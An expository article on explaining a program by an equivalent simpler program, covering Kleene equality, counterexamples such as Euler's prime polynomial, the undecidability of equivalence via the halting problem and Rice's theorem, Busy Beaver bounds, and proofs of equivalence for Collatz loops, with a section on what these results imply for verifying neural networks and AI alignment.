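# Explaining a program by an equivalent program: what equivalence means, how counterexamples refute it, and why it is undecidable in general

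## What it means for one program to explain another

A computer program is a finite text of instructions for turning an input into an output. Two programs are equivalent if they produce the same output for every input, even if their instructions are quite different. Compilers, which translate the code people write into machine instructions, routinely rely on equivalence when they replace slow code with fast code, because the replacement is safe only if the outputs stay the same.

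An equivalent program can also serve as an explanation. If a program is hard to follow and an equivalent one is easy to follow, anything a reader works out about the outputs of the easy program also holds for the hard one. This idea appeals to people who study neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on large tables of numbers (weights) that training sets, rather than a person. These researchers start with an exact description of a network but lack one that a person can use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can read every weight of a network and compute its output on any input, and still not understand it.

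### Programs and the functions they compute

The function a program computes pairs each input with the output the program gives for it. For example, one program might add 5 to a whole number and double the result, while another doubles the number and then adds 10. Both pair 1 with 12 and 2 with 14, and they agree on every whole number because 2(n + 5) = 2n + 10. A description of a program is extensional if it mentions only the function, and intensional if it also covers how the program is built or what steps it takes. Two programs are extensionally equivalent, or simply equivalent, when they compute the same function, even if their steps differ.

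Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Computation versus program* that two computations with the same output "are equivalent in that sense and a priori not in any ...". One of his examples is a program that checks whether two lists of N numbers are the same. One version compares all N pairs and keeps a running verdict, while another stops at the first mismatch. Both always give the same final verdict, but if the lists differ in their first entry, the first version takes N steps and the second takes one.

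A definition of equivalence has to cover programs that never finish on some inputs. For example, suppose a program keeps subtracting 2 from its input until it reaches 0, and then outputs 1. On 6 it halts after three subtractions. On 7 it goes from 1 to −1, never reaches 0, and runs forever. A program that halts on every input is called total, and one that may run forever on some inputs, like this one, is called partial. If a program runs forever on an input, the function it computes has no output for that input and is called undefined there.

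Ordinary equality is awkward when one side may have no value, so logicians use Kleene equality, named after Stephen Kleene and written ≃. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) defines f ≃ g to mean that, for each input, f and g are either both undefined or both defined and equal. The subtracting program and a program that always outputs 1 agree wherever both halt, but they are not equivalent, because on 7 only the second has an output. In an algebraic example from nLab's *Kleene equality*, x/x² and 1/x are Kleene-equal for every x, including 0, where neither has a value, but x²/x and x are not Kleene-equal at 0, where only x has a value.

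### The definition, and why equivalence is not enough

Let P be the target program, the one somebody wants to understand, and let E be a candidate explanation. Let D be the declared domain, the set of inputs over which somebody asserts that the two are equivalent. Then E explains P on D when

- E(x) ≃ P(x) for every x in D, and
- E is easier to understand than P.

E must be easier to understand than P, because the definition would be useless without this requirement. Every program is equivalent to itself, so every program would explain itself. Equivalence is also symmetric, so a tangled program would explain a clear one just as well as the clear one explains the tangled one. The requirement rules out both cases, because no program is easier to understand than itself and two programs cannot each be easier than the other.

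Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that an explanation of an opaque model is usually a separate model, meant to replicate most of what the opaque one does. Rudin objects that a completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model", so nobody would need the original. But an equivalent program has to equal the target only in the function it computes. Its text, which is what a person has to read, may look very different. Rudin is still right that the original would be unnecessary, since anyone with an exact and simpler equivalent could run that instead, as programmers often do with ordinary software.

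According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a more faithful explanation of a model is closer to a full copy of it, and so harder to understand, unless the model is simple enough to be its own explanation. That seems right for many models, but it doesn't always hold, because a program may be far more complicated than the function it computes. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes padding a program with steps that add some number m and then subtract it again. The padded program computes the same function, and since m can be any number, every computable function has infinitely many programs. Removing the padding gives an explanation that is simpler than the padded program and still perfectly faithful to it.

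The published work closest to the two-part definition is probably *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026). It starts from Robert Kowalski's 1979 slogan, "Algorithm = Logic + Control", which implies that a programmer can change a program's control to make it faster while keeping its logic fixed. The paper proposes keeping a network's input-output behaviour fixed in the same way and rearranging its structure to make it easier to understand. It also divides the description length of a model's behaviour into the length of the explanation and the length of the corrections needed to recover the true behaviour from it. If the explanation is exactly equivalent to the model, no corrections are needed and only the complexity of the explanation remains.

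The definition is weakest on how to measure that complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain a classifier's behaviour near one input by a simpler model, and suggest measuring complexity by the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear formula. Such counts are convenient, but a shorter description is not always clearer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a zip file is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) holds that an algorithm should be both a succinct and an intelligible description of the programs that implement it. On Seiller's account, the full list of a network's weights is exact but not informative in that way.

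Seiller also proves, by counting, that the share of programs of size n with a description much smaller than themselves tends to zero as n grows. The theorem concerns descriptions of how a program is organised, so it does not rule out short equivalent programs. For example, a program full of random padding has a short equivalent, even though its organisation has no short description.

An equivalent program may produce the same outputs as its target through different intermediate steps, in which case it explains what the target computes but not how. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call matching outputs behavioural faithfulness. They also require explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the explanation's intermediate steps match the model's, layer by layer.

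### A loop and a formula

Here is a target program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n.

```
read n
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
output s
```

The candidate explanation is a one-line program that reads n and outputs n(n + 1)/2. The declared domain is every whole number from 0 up, and both programs use whole numbers of unlimited size. For n = 4, the variable s takes the values 1, 3, 6 and 10, and the formula gives 4 × 5/2 = 10.

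We can prove the two programs equivalent for every n at once by finding a statement about the loop that stays true from one pass to the next. One such statement is that s = i(i + 1)/2 whenever the machine reaches the test "i < n".

1. At the first test i = 0 and s = 0, and 0 × 1/2 = 0, so the statement holds.
2. Suppose it holds at some test and the loop runs once more. The new value of i is i + 1, and the new value of s is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1). Taking out the common factor (i + 1) turns this into (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same statement with i + 1 in place of i. So it holds at the next test too.
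3. Since i starts at 0 and grows by 1 on each pass, the loop stops after n passes, with i = n. At that point s = n(n + 1)/2, and this is the output.

This is a proof by mathematical induction. Step 2 works for any i, so the three steps cover infinitely many inputs. Step 3 also shows that the loop always halts on the declared domain, so there are no undefined cases to compare.

The formula is clearly easier to understand when the goal is to predict outputs. Anybody can use it to find the output for n = 1,000,000 with one multiplication and one halving (it is 500,000,500,000), while the loop takes a million passes. The formula also shows that doubling a large n roughly quadruples the output. Somebody who wants to know what the program is for might learn more from the loop, which visibly adds up numbers. This example supports Gauderis and colleagues' general point that the quality of an explanation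 depends on the goals and abilities of the person interpreting it.

The proof covers only the declared domain. When n = −3, the loop never starts, so the target outputs 0, while the formula gives (−3)(−2)/2 = 3. The proof also depends on the assumption that numbers can be unlimited in size. On a machine that stores whole numbers from 0 to 4,294,967,295 and then wraps round to 0, the programs agree up to n = 65,535 and first differ at n = 65,536. The true sum for that input, 2,147,516,416, still fits, but the product n(n + 1) does not, so the formula yields 32,768.

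### Forty primes and then a square

The next target reads a whole number n, computes n × n + n + 41, and tests whether the result is prime by trying every possible divisor. It outputs "yes" if the result is prime and "no" otherwise. The candidate explanation is easy to understand because it ignores n and always outputs "yes". The declared domain is again 0, 1, 2 and so on.

The evidence for it looks excellent at first. The values begin 41, 43, 47, 53, and all of them are prime up to 1601, at n = 39. Leonhard Euler mentioned the progression in a brief remark at the end of a letter to Johann Bernoulli III, and as Heffernan, Lord and MacHale recount in *Euler's prime-producing polynomial revisited*, it became famous for yielding forty different primes in a row. At n = 40 the run ends:

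40 × 40 + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41 × 41 = 1681.

On input 40, the target outputs "no" and the candidate outputs "yes", so the explanation is false. An input in the declared domain on which the two programs behave differently, such as 40, is a counterexample. The programs agree again on some later inputs. After 1681, OEIS's *A202018*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists 1763, 1847, 1933 and 2021. The numbers 1763 (41 × 43) and 2021 (43 × 47) are composite, but 1847 and 1933 are prime, so the candidate is right at n = 42 and n = 43.

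Algebra reveals counterexamples that the forty tests missed. If n is a multiple of 41, then n × n, n and 41 are all divisible by 41, and so is their sum, so 41, 82, 123 and every later multiple are counterexamples too. Harvey Mudd College's *Formula for Primes?* states that, apart from constants, no polynomial with whole-number coefficients gives a prime at every natural number, so "always yes" had to fail for some n.

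If both programs stay the same but the declared domain becomes the whole numbers from 0 to 39, the false explanation becomes true, and forty runs of the target are enough to prove it. Heffernan and colleagues note that the value at −n is the same as the value at n − 1, so the same forty runs prove that "always yes" is correct on all eighty whole numbers from −40 to 39.

The algebraic example works the same way, since x²/x and x are Kleene-equal once the declared domain excludes 0. nLab gives another repair, which keeps the domain and changes the right-hand side so that it also has no value at 0. The corresponding repair for the prime example would be a candidate that outputs "yes" for n below 40 and runs the full divisor test otherwise. That candidate is equivalent to the target on the whole original domain, but it explains nothing because it contains the target and is no easier to read.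 Shrinking the domain keeps the explanation simple but makes it cover fewer inputs. With only one input left, the explanation is empty, because a program that prints a fixed answer can match any target that halts on that input.

### What running the programs can settle

A single input refuted "always yes", but no finite number of tests could have proved the formula for the sum, because some inputs always remain untested on an infinite domain. Suppose the formula matches the original program for every n up to some large N. A program that outputs n(n + 1)/2 for n up to N, and 0 for anything larger, would pass the same tests and be wrong for every larger n. On a finite domain, running both programs on every input and finding that they agree proves equivalence, provided they halt. Agreement on most inputs, or on a large sample of them, is a weaker relation called approximate equivalence, and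 must be described as such.

Running two programs on the same input proves that they aren't equivalent if they output different values. If programs may be partial, though, one may output a value while the other is still running, which doesn't settle whether they are equivalent. On the input 7, for example, "always output 1" outputs 1 while the subtracting program keeps running, and no amount of waiting shows that the subtracting program will never stop. We can show that by reasoning about its text, because repeatedly subtracting 2 from an odd number never gives 0.

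In computability theory, the branch of logic that studies what algorithms can and cannot do, a yes-or-no question is decidable if a single algorithm answers it correctly in every instance. For example, long division decides whether one whole number divides another. A question is undecidable if no such algorithm exists, and semi-decidable if some algorithm always confirms a yes but may run forever on a no. Whether a given program halts on a given input is semi-decidable, since one can run it and wait, but Alan Turing proved that it is undecidable. Emil Post showed in 1944 that if a question and its opposite are both semi-decidable, the question is decidable, because one can alternate between steps of the two algorithms until one of them confirms its answer, as one must.

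Whether two total programs on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on differ somewhere is semi-decidable. A search can run both programs on 0, then both on 1, and so on, stopping at the first difference. On the prime example, it stops at the forty-first input. On the sum, it would run forever, and no one could tell that from the search alone. Equivalence is undecidable in general, which follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. No single method can therefore decide equivalence for all pairs of programs, but it is still possible to prove that a particular pair is equivalent, as with the loop and the formula.

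## Two programs that agree only if a third never halts

The proof that no algorithm decides equivalence starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program M ever halts on a given input w. Turing's result that no algorithm answers it in every case has a short proof, which Machiry, in *Undecidability of Program Properties*, gives in code. Suppose somebody had written a total program H that takes the text of a program P and an input x, and outputs "yes" if P halts on x and "no" if it doesn't. They could then write another program, D, that uses H:

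```
D(P):
    if H(P, P) = "yes": loop forever
    otherwise: halt
```

D takes the text of a program as input, and D is itself a program, so we can run D on its own text. If D halts on its own text, H outputs "yes", which makes D loop forever. If D never halts on its own text, H outputs "no", which makes D halt. Both cases are contradictory. If H existed, we could easily write D, so H can't exist.

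### From halting to equivalence

Take any program M and any input w, and write two small programs that each read a whole number n.

```
A(n):
    run M on w for n steps
    if M has halted by then: return 1
    otherwise: return 0

Z(n):
    return 0
```

1. Both programs are total. Z returns at once, and A simulates at most n steps of M before it returns.
2. If M never halts on w, then A returns 0 for every n, so A and Z are equivalent.
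3. If M halts on w after t steps, then A returns 0 for every n below t and 1 from n = t onwards, so A and Z are not equivalent.
4. So A and Z are equivalent exactly when M never halts on w. Anyone with a general test for equivalence could write out A and Z for any M and w, apply the test, and learn whether M halts. No algorithm can do that, so no general test for equivalence exists.

Logicians call this translation from one question into another a reduction. For example, let M be the earlier program that keeps subtracting 2 until it reaches 0, and count each subtraction as one step. If w is 6, A returns 0 for n = 0, 1 and 2, and 1 from n = 3 onwards. If w is 7, A always returns 0, so Z is a perfect explanation of it.

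A general equivalence test could settle hard mathematical problems. Suppose M searches through all positive whole numbers a, b, c and k, with k above 2, and halts if it finds a case where aᵏ + bᵏ = cᵏ. Then A is equivalent to Z exactly if Fermat's Last Theorem is true, so the test would have settled a problem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to solve. Machiry uses the same theorem to argue that the program analysis software engineers would like would also give them "mathematical superpowers".

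A and Z always halt, even if M runs forever, because A runs only a limited number of M's steps on each input. Deciding whether they are equivalent is difficult because there are infinitely many inputs to compare. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, proves essentially this result for primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of passes is fixed before the loop begins. Such programs always halt, but their equivalence is still undecidable. Ianovski, Miller and colleagues (2013), in *Complexity of equivalence relations and preorders from computability theory*, prove that equivalence is undecidable even for fast programs, with a built-in clock that stops them after a number of steps proportional to the square of the input's length.

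### How far a search has to go

If A and Z differ, the least counterexample is the number of steps M takes to halt, so no algorithm can compute from the texts of two total programs how many inputs are enough to test. If one could, we could decide whether the programs are equivalent by running both on every input up to that number. Therefore, some pair of total programs agrees on every input up to 10 to the power of the combined length of their texts and differs on a later one.

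The Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, asks how many steps a Turing machine of a given size can take before halting. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a table with one row for each of the machine's states. S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol machine can take before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. The proof, which was checked step by step with the software Coq, determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts.

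So if M is a five-state machine starting on a tape of zeros, and A and Z agree for every n from 0 through 47,176,870, they are equivalent. For the machine that holds the record, A and Z agree on every input from 0 through 47,176,869, a much longer run than the forty primes in a row, and differ at 47,176,870.

With six states, a search is hopeless. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* describes a machine, discovered in June 2025 by a contributor called mxdys, that halts only after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. Here 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, each one the exponent of the ten below it. A tower of 10↑↑8 tens is 10↑↑10↑↑8, and a tower of that many tens is the bound for the machine. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) notes that writing out such numbers in standard notation is physically impossible. For this machine, "always return 0" would be false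 but would pass every test that anyone could run on A.

### When the programs may run forever

No algorithm can confirm every difference between partial programs, though the search described for total programs can do so for them. Let B be the program that ignores its input, runs M on w, and then returns 0. If M halts on w, B returns 0 for every input and is equivalent to Z. If M never halts on w, B never returns and is not equivalent to Z. An algorithm that could always confirm a difference between B and Z could therefore always confirm that M never halts on w. Since we can already confirm that M halts by running it, halting would then be decidable by Post's argument.

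A and Z are equivalent exactly when M never halts, so no algorithm can confirm every equivalence. For partial programs, then, neither equivalence nor nonequivalence is semi-decidable.

Logicians classify undecidable questions by how many alternations of "for every" and "there is" it takes to state them. Equivalence of two total programs needs only one "for every", because it means that for every input n, the two programs give the same output. For any given n, we can check this by running both programs. Questions of this form belong to a level called Π⁰₁. Matos proves that equivalence of primitive recursive functions is Π⁰₁-complete, which means that it belongs to this level and that an algorithm can translate any other question at the level into it.

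Two partial programs are equivalent exactly if, for every input x and every number of steps s, whenever either program halts on x within s steps, there is a number of steps t within which both halt on x with the same output. The "there is" after the "for every" puts the question at the next level, Π⁰₂. Equivalence of partial programs is Π⁰₂-complete, and Matos's proof uses a version of B that runs a program f on x and then returns 0. This version is equivalent to Z exactly if f is total, meaning that it halts on every input, and deciding whether a program is total was already known to be Π⁰₂-complete.

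An oracle that correctly answers every halting question illustrates the gap between the levels. With it, we could decide whether two total programs are equivalent by asking whether the search for a difference ever halts. For partial programs, we could only settle each input separately, by asking whether each program halts on it and comparing the outputs if both do. Because there are infinitely many inputs, we could confirm a difference but not, in general, an equivalence.

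Writing a program to meet a specification is harder still. *Program Synthesis is Σ⁰₃-Complete* (2024) places it one level higher because the question adds "there is a program such that" before "for every input". Even with an oracle for checking finished programs, the search for a correct program would be only semi-decidable.

### Holding the explanation fixed

Someone may have one candidate explanation and want to know which programs it explains. This is no easier in general, because the proof above used the same Z throughout and only A depended on M and w.

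Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, extends this to nearly every question about what programs compute. A property of programs is extensional if any two equivalent programs either both have it or both lack it, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem is that every non-trivial extensional property is undecidable. Returning 0 on input 5 is such a property, but containing fewer than 100 lines isn't, because equivalent programs can differ in length.

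The proof is another reduction. Let N be a program that never halts on any input, and suppose that N lacks the property. (If N has it, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let F be a program that has the property. For any M and w, let T be a program that first runs M on w and then does whatever F does with its input. If M halts on w, T is equivalent to F and has the property; otherwise, T is equivalent to N and lacks it. A test for the property would therefore decide whether M halts on w.

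For any fixed program E, "is equivalent to E" is an extensional property, and it's non-trivial because some programs are equivalent to E and others aren't. *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (2017) restates Rice's theorem in terms of equivalence classes. If we group all programs by the function they compute, no algorithm can tell whether a program belongs to a given group.

Rice's theorem covers programs in general, including partial ones, and Matos notes that it is false for primitive recursive functions. For example, we can decide whether a total program returns 0 on input 5 by running it. But whether a fixed explanation matches a given program remains undecidable for total programs, even when the explanation is as simple as the formula n(n + 1)/2 from the earlier example. Given a program M and an input w, we can write a target program that outputs n(n + 1)/2 if M has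 not halted on w within n steps, and one more than that if it has. The target always halts, and the formula explains it exactly when M never halts on w, so a general test for whether the formula explains a program would decide the halting problem.

### True equivalences without a proof

The formula for the sum was proved by induction, but no single proof system can prove every true equivalence if it is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, and a computer can check its proofs. Suppose such a system could prove every true equivalence between a program like A and Z. A computer could then check all possible texts in order of length for a proof that A and Z are equivalent, while also running M on w. Either it would eventually find a proof, which would show that M never halts on w, or M would halt. Since no algorithm can settle this for every M and w, some true equivalences have no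 proof in the system.

Mathematicians have built machines for which this happens. ZFC is the standard system of axioms for set theory, and nearly all ordinary mathematics fits within it. According to a post by the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the smallest known Turing machine that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove to halt seems to have 549 states. If this machine halted, a list of its steps would give a proof in ZFC that it halts, so it must run forever. The matching A is therefore equivalent to Z, but ZFC cannot prove the equivalence (assuming, as nearly all mathematicians do, that ZFC is consistent).

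The programs in question need not be large or obscure. Case and Ralston (2016), in *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties*, start from any program p and any sound, mechanically checkable system T that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. They build a second program that is easily seen to be equivalent to p, although T cannot prove it. Suppose p is the formula for the sum. The second program, q, does the following on input x:

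- It spends x steps looking for a proof in T that q and p are equivalent.
- If it finds one, it outputs p(x) + 1.
- Otherwise, it outputs p(x).

A theorem of Kleene's allows q to refer to its own text. If T contained such a proof, q would find it on every large enough input and output something different from p. T would then prove a false statement, contradicting its soundness. So no such proof exists, the search always fails, and q always outputs p(x). Case and Ralston show that q's length and running time exceed p's only by small constant factors, apart from the time needed to read the input.

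The argument that p and q are equivalent is short and convincing, but it relies on T being sound, which T can't prove. A stronger system that includes T's soundness as an axiom can prove this equivalence, but there are other true equivalences it can't prove. Case and Ralston also construct an artificial programming language in which T proves no true equivalence between programs with different texts, so how much a proof system can prove depends partly on the programming language.

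### Where equivalence can still be decided

Proofs about particular programs are still possible, like the one for the loop and the formula. Blanchard and colleagues settled well over a hundred million halting questions. Some individual cases are hard for other reasons. BusyBeaverWiki lists a six-state machine, Antihydra, whose halting depends on a problem like the Collatz conjecture, a question about a short arithmetic loop.

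Equivalence may also be decidable if both programs come from a restricted language. Suppose each program can only add and multiply whole numbers and its input n. Each program then computes a polynomial, and we can find an upper limit d on the highest power of n by reading the programs. Two different polynomials with no power above d can agree on at most d inputs, so agreement on d + 1 inputs proves that the programs are equivalent. For example, 2(n + 5) and 2n + 10 have d = 1 and agree on n = 1 and n = 2, so they agree on every input. For programs in general, there is no computable bound on how far we must search for a counterexample.

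Running both programs on every input in a finite declared domain is guaranteed to show whether they are equivalent only if both always halt. Comparing B with Z is as hard on one input as on infinitely many, because B runs M on w before returning 0, so whether B and Z agree on even one input depends on whether M halts on w.

### The objection that real computers are finite

A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so strictly speaking none of these theorems applies to it. A computer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible configurations, so a program that runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without outside input must have repeated a configuration and will loop forever. Halting and equivalence are therefore both decidable for such a machine.

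This is correct, but the method it gives is impractical for most programs. Suppose two programs each read two 64-bit numbers, which is ordinary for a small piece of code. There are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years. A billion such computers would need about ten trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. With a single 64-bit input, one computer would need about 585 years and a thousand computers about seven months, so exhaustive testing stops being practical at around that size.

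Waiting for a repeated configuration is even worse. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give the example of one megabit of memory, which has 2 to the power of a million configurations, a number with 301,030 digits. They also answer the objection by arguing that checking a finite computer takes a much bigger computer, and that each checker needs a bigger one to check it. This emphasis on size seems slightly off, because a checker can detect a cycle by running two copies of the program, one at twice the speed of the other, and seeing whether they ever meet in the same configuration. That takes roughly double the memory, so the obstacle is time rather than memory. A clever method can't always avoid the wait, since a version of the argument about D with a time limit shows that no algorithm can predict every program's behaviour much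 faster than by running it.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a different reply to Melo and colleagues. Limiting a system to finite memory makes its properties decidable for one fixed configuration at a time, but it doesn't give an algorithm for claims about all finite configurations at once. Gumbau Mezquita bases this on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. The proof encodes a machine's run as a grid of times and tape positions, and a finite grid ending in a halt exists exactly when the machine halts.

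This matters for a program meant to run on computers of any size, because "equivalent at every memory size" is again a claim about infinitely many cases. It matters much less for explaining one particular network, whose size is fixed. Gumbau Mezquita is concerned with systems that rewrite themselves, where a certificate for one version may not cover the next, but accepts that each fixed version is decidable in principle, though this could take an impractical amount of computation.

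### Rice's theorem applied to neural circuits and AI models

Several papers use Rice's theorem to argue that no general method can exist for understanding or verifying neural systems. Whether their conclusions apply to a real network depends on what the papers assume about unbounded computation.

In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) model a circuit as a network of nodes that each store one symbol. At every time step, a node computes its next symbol from its own symbol, those of the nodes that feed into it, and perhaps one symbol of input. They define reverse-engineering a circuit as producing a program of limited length that takes a desired kind of input-output behaviour and returns the smallest set of changes to the nodes that would bring it about. They ask for changes rather than only matching outputs because they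 want to explain how the circuit computes its function.

The smallest set of changes is empty exactly when the circuit already behaves as desired. A method that found this set for every circuit would therefore decide whether any given circuit has the desired behaviour. Rice's theorem rules this out if the circuits can compute everything that Turing machines can.

For that, Gurushankar and Grover need an infinite set of symbols, such as all fractions, so that a single node can hold unlimited information. They prove that with finitely many symbols the circuits are equivalent to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states, and they say that the reverse-engineering problem is then decidable. This case includes the artificial networks in use today, since a node that stores a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values. Questions about recurrent networks, which feed their outputs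 back in as inputs, can also be undecidable if the networks' numbers have unlimited precision. The paper also gives small circuits that can be reverse-engineered. In one, a message travels along the diagonal of a grid, and a very short program can compute which nodes to change to redirect the message.

Melo and colleagues pair an AI model with a judge, a function that approves or rejects each output given the input. They ask whether the judge would approve the model's output on every input, and conclude from Rice's theorem that this is undecidable for an arbitrary model. The result depends on their treating an AI model as any program a Turing machine can run. They acknowledge that an ordinary feed-forward network, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers, is different. It always halts, and if its input is L bits long, one can check all 2ᴸ inputs.

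Their proposed remedy is to build AI systems that always halt, which they say makes alignment and other properties decidable. This is not true in general, and A is a counterexample. A always halts, but if the judge approves only the output 0, deciding whether it would approve all of A's outputs means deciding whether M ever halts. The remedy works if the number of steps has a fixed limit that is the same for every input, because a program can read only so much of its input in that time, so only finitely many cases matter. The global step counter that Melo and colleagues suggest would provide such a limit. In their feed-forward example, decidability depends as much on the fixed input length as on the guarantee of halting.

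A deployed language model that produces one output from a text of limited length also has a finite declared domain. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces and an input of 1,000 of them, it would have about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. Its equivalence to a simpler program over that domain is decidable, but there are too many inputs to try them all. The assumption of unbounded computation fits better when the model is part of an agent that runs in a loop and can keep writing to external storage. Melo and colleagues give the loop as an example of how a decidable component can become part of an undecidable system. Even then, the storage must be able to grow with no limit fixed in advance.

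*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) collects results that divide in the same way. Deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property on all inputs is undecidable for architectures as powerful as Turing machines. For feed-forward networks it is NP-hard, or at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. Checking simple properties is decidable for one simplified kind of transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but even this can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

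## Two pairs of loops proved equivalent

The loop and the formula for the sum were easy to prove equivalent because the loop clearly stops and the formula has no loop whose steps must be matched to it. Computer scientists have also proved equivalence for programs that nobody could show to halt, and for pairs of loops whose variables hold different values partway through a run.

### Two programs that may never halt

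The Collatz sequence starts from a whole number and follows one rule: halve an even number, and triple an odd number and add 1. The sequence from 6 is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The sequence from 27 takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1.

Ciobâcă, Lucanu and colleagues (2016), in *A Language-Independent Proof System for Full Program Equivalence*, took two programs that count the numbers in the sequence up to the first 1. One is in a language with loops, and the other is in a language where functions repeat work by calling themselves. With the variables renamed, the loop is

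```
c := n
k := 1
while c ≠ 1:
    k := k + 1
    if c is odd: c := 3c + 1
    otherwise:   c := c/2
output k
```

and the function is

```
f(m, a):
    if m = 1:    return a
    if m is odd: return f(3m + 1, a + 1)
    otherwise:   return f(m/2, a + 1)

output f(n, 1)
```

On 6, both output 9. In 2016 nobody had proved the conjecture, even though Paul Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof, and Ciobâcă and colleagues thought a proof was beyond the mathematics of the day. They therefore couldn't use the obvious approach of showing that both programs always halt and then that their outputs match. They needed a method that works without knowing whether the programs halt.

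They distinguish three relations between programs:

- Partial equivalence: the programs give the same output on every input where both halt.
- Total equivalence: both programs halt on every input and give the same output.
- Full equivalence: extensional equivalence under another name, so on each input either both programs run forever or both halt with the same output.

Partial equivalence is much weaker than full equivalence. A program that never halts is partially equivalent to every program, including "return 0" and "return 1", which are not partially equivalent to each other. So a compiler that made a series of changes, each preserving only partial equivalence, could turn a program into almost any other program.

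The two Collatz programs are fully equivalent on all whole numbers, including some on which they are known never to halt. For example, both run forever when started at 0, because half of 0 is 0.

### Why a circular argument can be sound

The proof depends on a relational invariant, a statement that relates the variables of two programs and holds whenever the programs reach matching points in their loops. Here the matching points are the loop's test and the start of each call to f, and the invariant is that c = m and k = a.

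1. At the start, c and m are both n, and k and a are both 1.
2. If the current number is 1, the loop outputs k and the function returns a, which are equal.
3. Otherwise both programs add 1 to their counter and apply the same rule to the same number, so the invariant holds again at the next test and the next call.

Neither program can halt without the other, and the argument holds whether or not the sequence ever reaches 1. The earlier induction for the sum could also give the number of passes the loop makes. Nobody knows a general formula for that number here, so Ciobâcă and colleagues use a rule they call Circularity. Suppose we want to show that two programs, in some related pair of states, will either both run forever or both halt with matching outputs. The rule lets us run each program for at least one step and then finish the proof by assuming the claim we set out to prove.

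Assuming the conclusion, normally a fallacy, is safe here because each program takes at least one step before every use of the assumption. If we use it finitely many times, the programs halt with matching outputs. If we use it infinitely many times, both programs run forever. So one program cannot halt while the other runs forever.

If the rule required progress from only one program, it would be useless, because it could be used to "prove" that a program that never halts is equivalent to one that does. For example, if an endless loop that does nothing is paired with the program "return 0", one pass of the loop returns the pair to its starting state without running any of "return 0", and the weakened rule would then count the two as equivalent.

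It is easy to make a mistake when writing out such a proof. Ciobâcă, Lucanu and colleagues had earlier published an eleven-line derivation for a similar pair of Collatz programs in *A Language-Independent Proof System for Mutual Program Equivalence* (2014). They state that their system's proofs were not checked by computer. The derivation treats n = 0 as the case where both programs stop, but they stop at n = 1 and would run forever from 0. The programs are equivalent and the mistake looks easy to repair, but a mechanical checker would have rejected that line.

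Circular reasoning can also cover infinitely many pairs of programs with one proof. In *Program Equivalence by Circular Reasoning*, Lucanu and Rusu (2013) consider the translation of "for I from A to B do S" into a while loop that increases I explicitly. They leave the body S unspecified, so the proof covers every body that doesn't change I or anything in A or B. If their automatic prover stops with success, the programs are equivalent, and if it stops with failure, they aren't. It may also run forever without giving an answer. Because equivalence is undecidable, no sound prover can settle every pair.

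Lucanu and Rusu also compare two programs that are supposed to run forever. One produces 0, 1, 0, 1 endlessly, and the other interleaves endless streams of 0s and 1s. Full equivalence treats any two endless runs as the same, so Lucanu and Rusu instead use a relation that compares what the programs produce as they run.

### When the candidate is "always return 1"

A modified Collatz loop outputs 1, rather than k, when it stops. With the positive whole numbers as the declared domain, this loop is equivalent to the candidate explanation "always return 1" exactly if the Collatz conjecture is true.

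The loop and "always return 1" are partially equivalent because whenever both halt, both output 1. The whole difficulty of the conjecture is therefore in getting from partial to full equivalence. The Circularity rule can't do this, because it requires both programs to take new steps each time round, and "always return 1" finishes almost at once while the loop may have 111 passes left. We would still have to prove that the loop halts from every starting number.

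Running the loop could refute the candidate if some starting number led into a cycle that avoids 1. The run would eventually repeat a number, which would show that the conjecture is false. If the numbers grew forever instead, no run could show it.

The recursive function was easy to prove equivalent to the loop because it visits the same numbers in the same order. That similarity also makes it a poor explanation, since anyone baffled by the loop will probably be baffled by the function too. "Always return 1" would explain far more because it leaves out the sequence, but proving it requires understanding where the sequence goes. Some simple explanations are easier to prove, such as the formula for the sum, which took three short steps, but an easy proof may just mean that the two programs are nearly the same.

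### Relational Hoare logic

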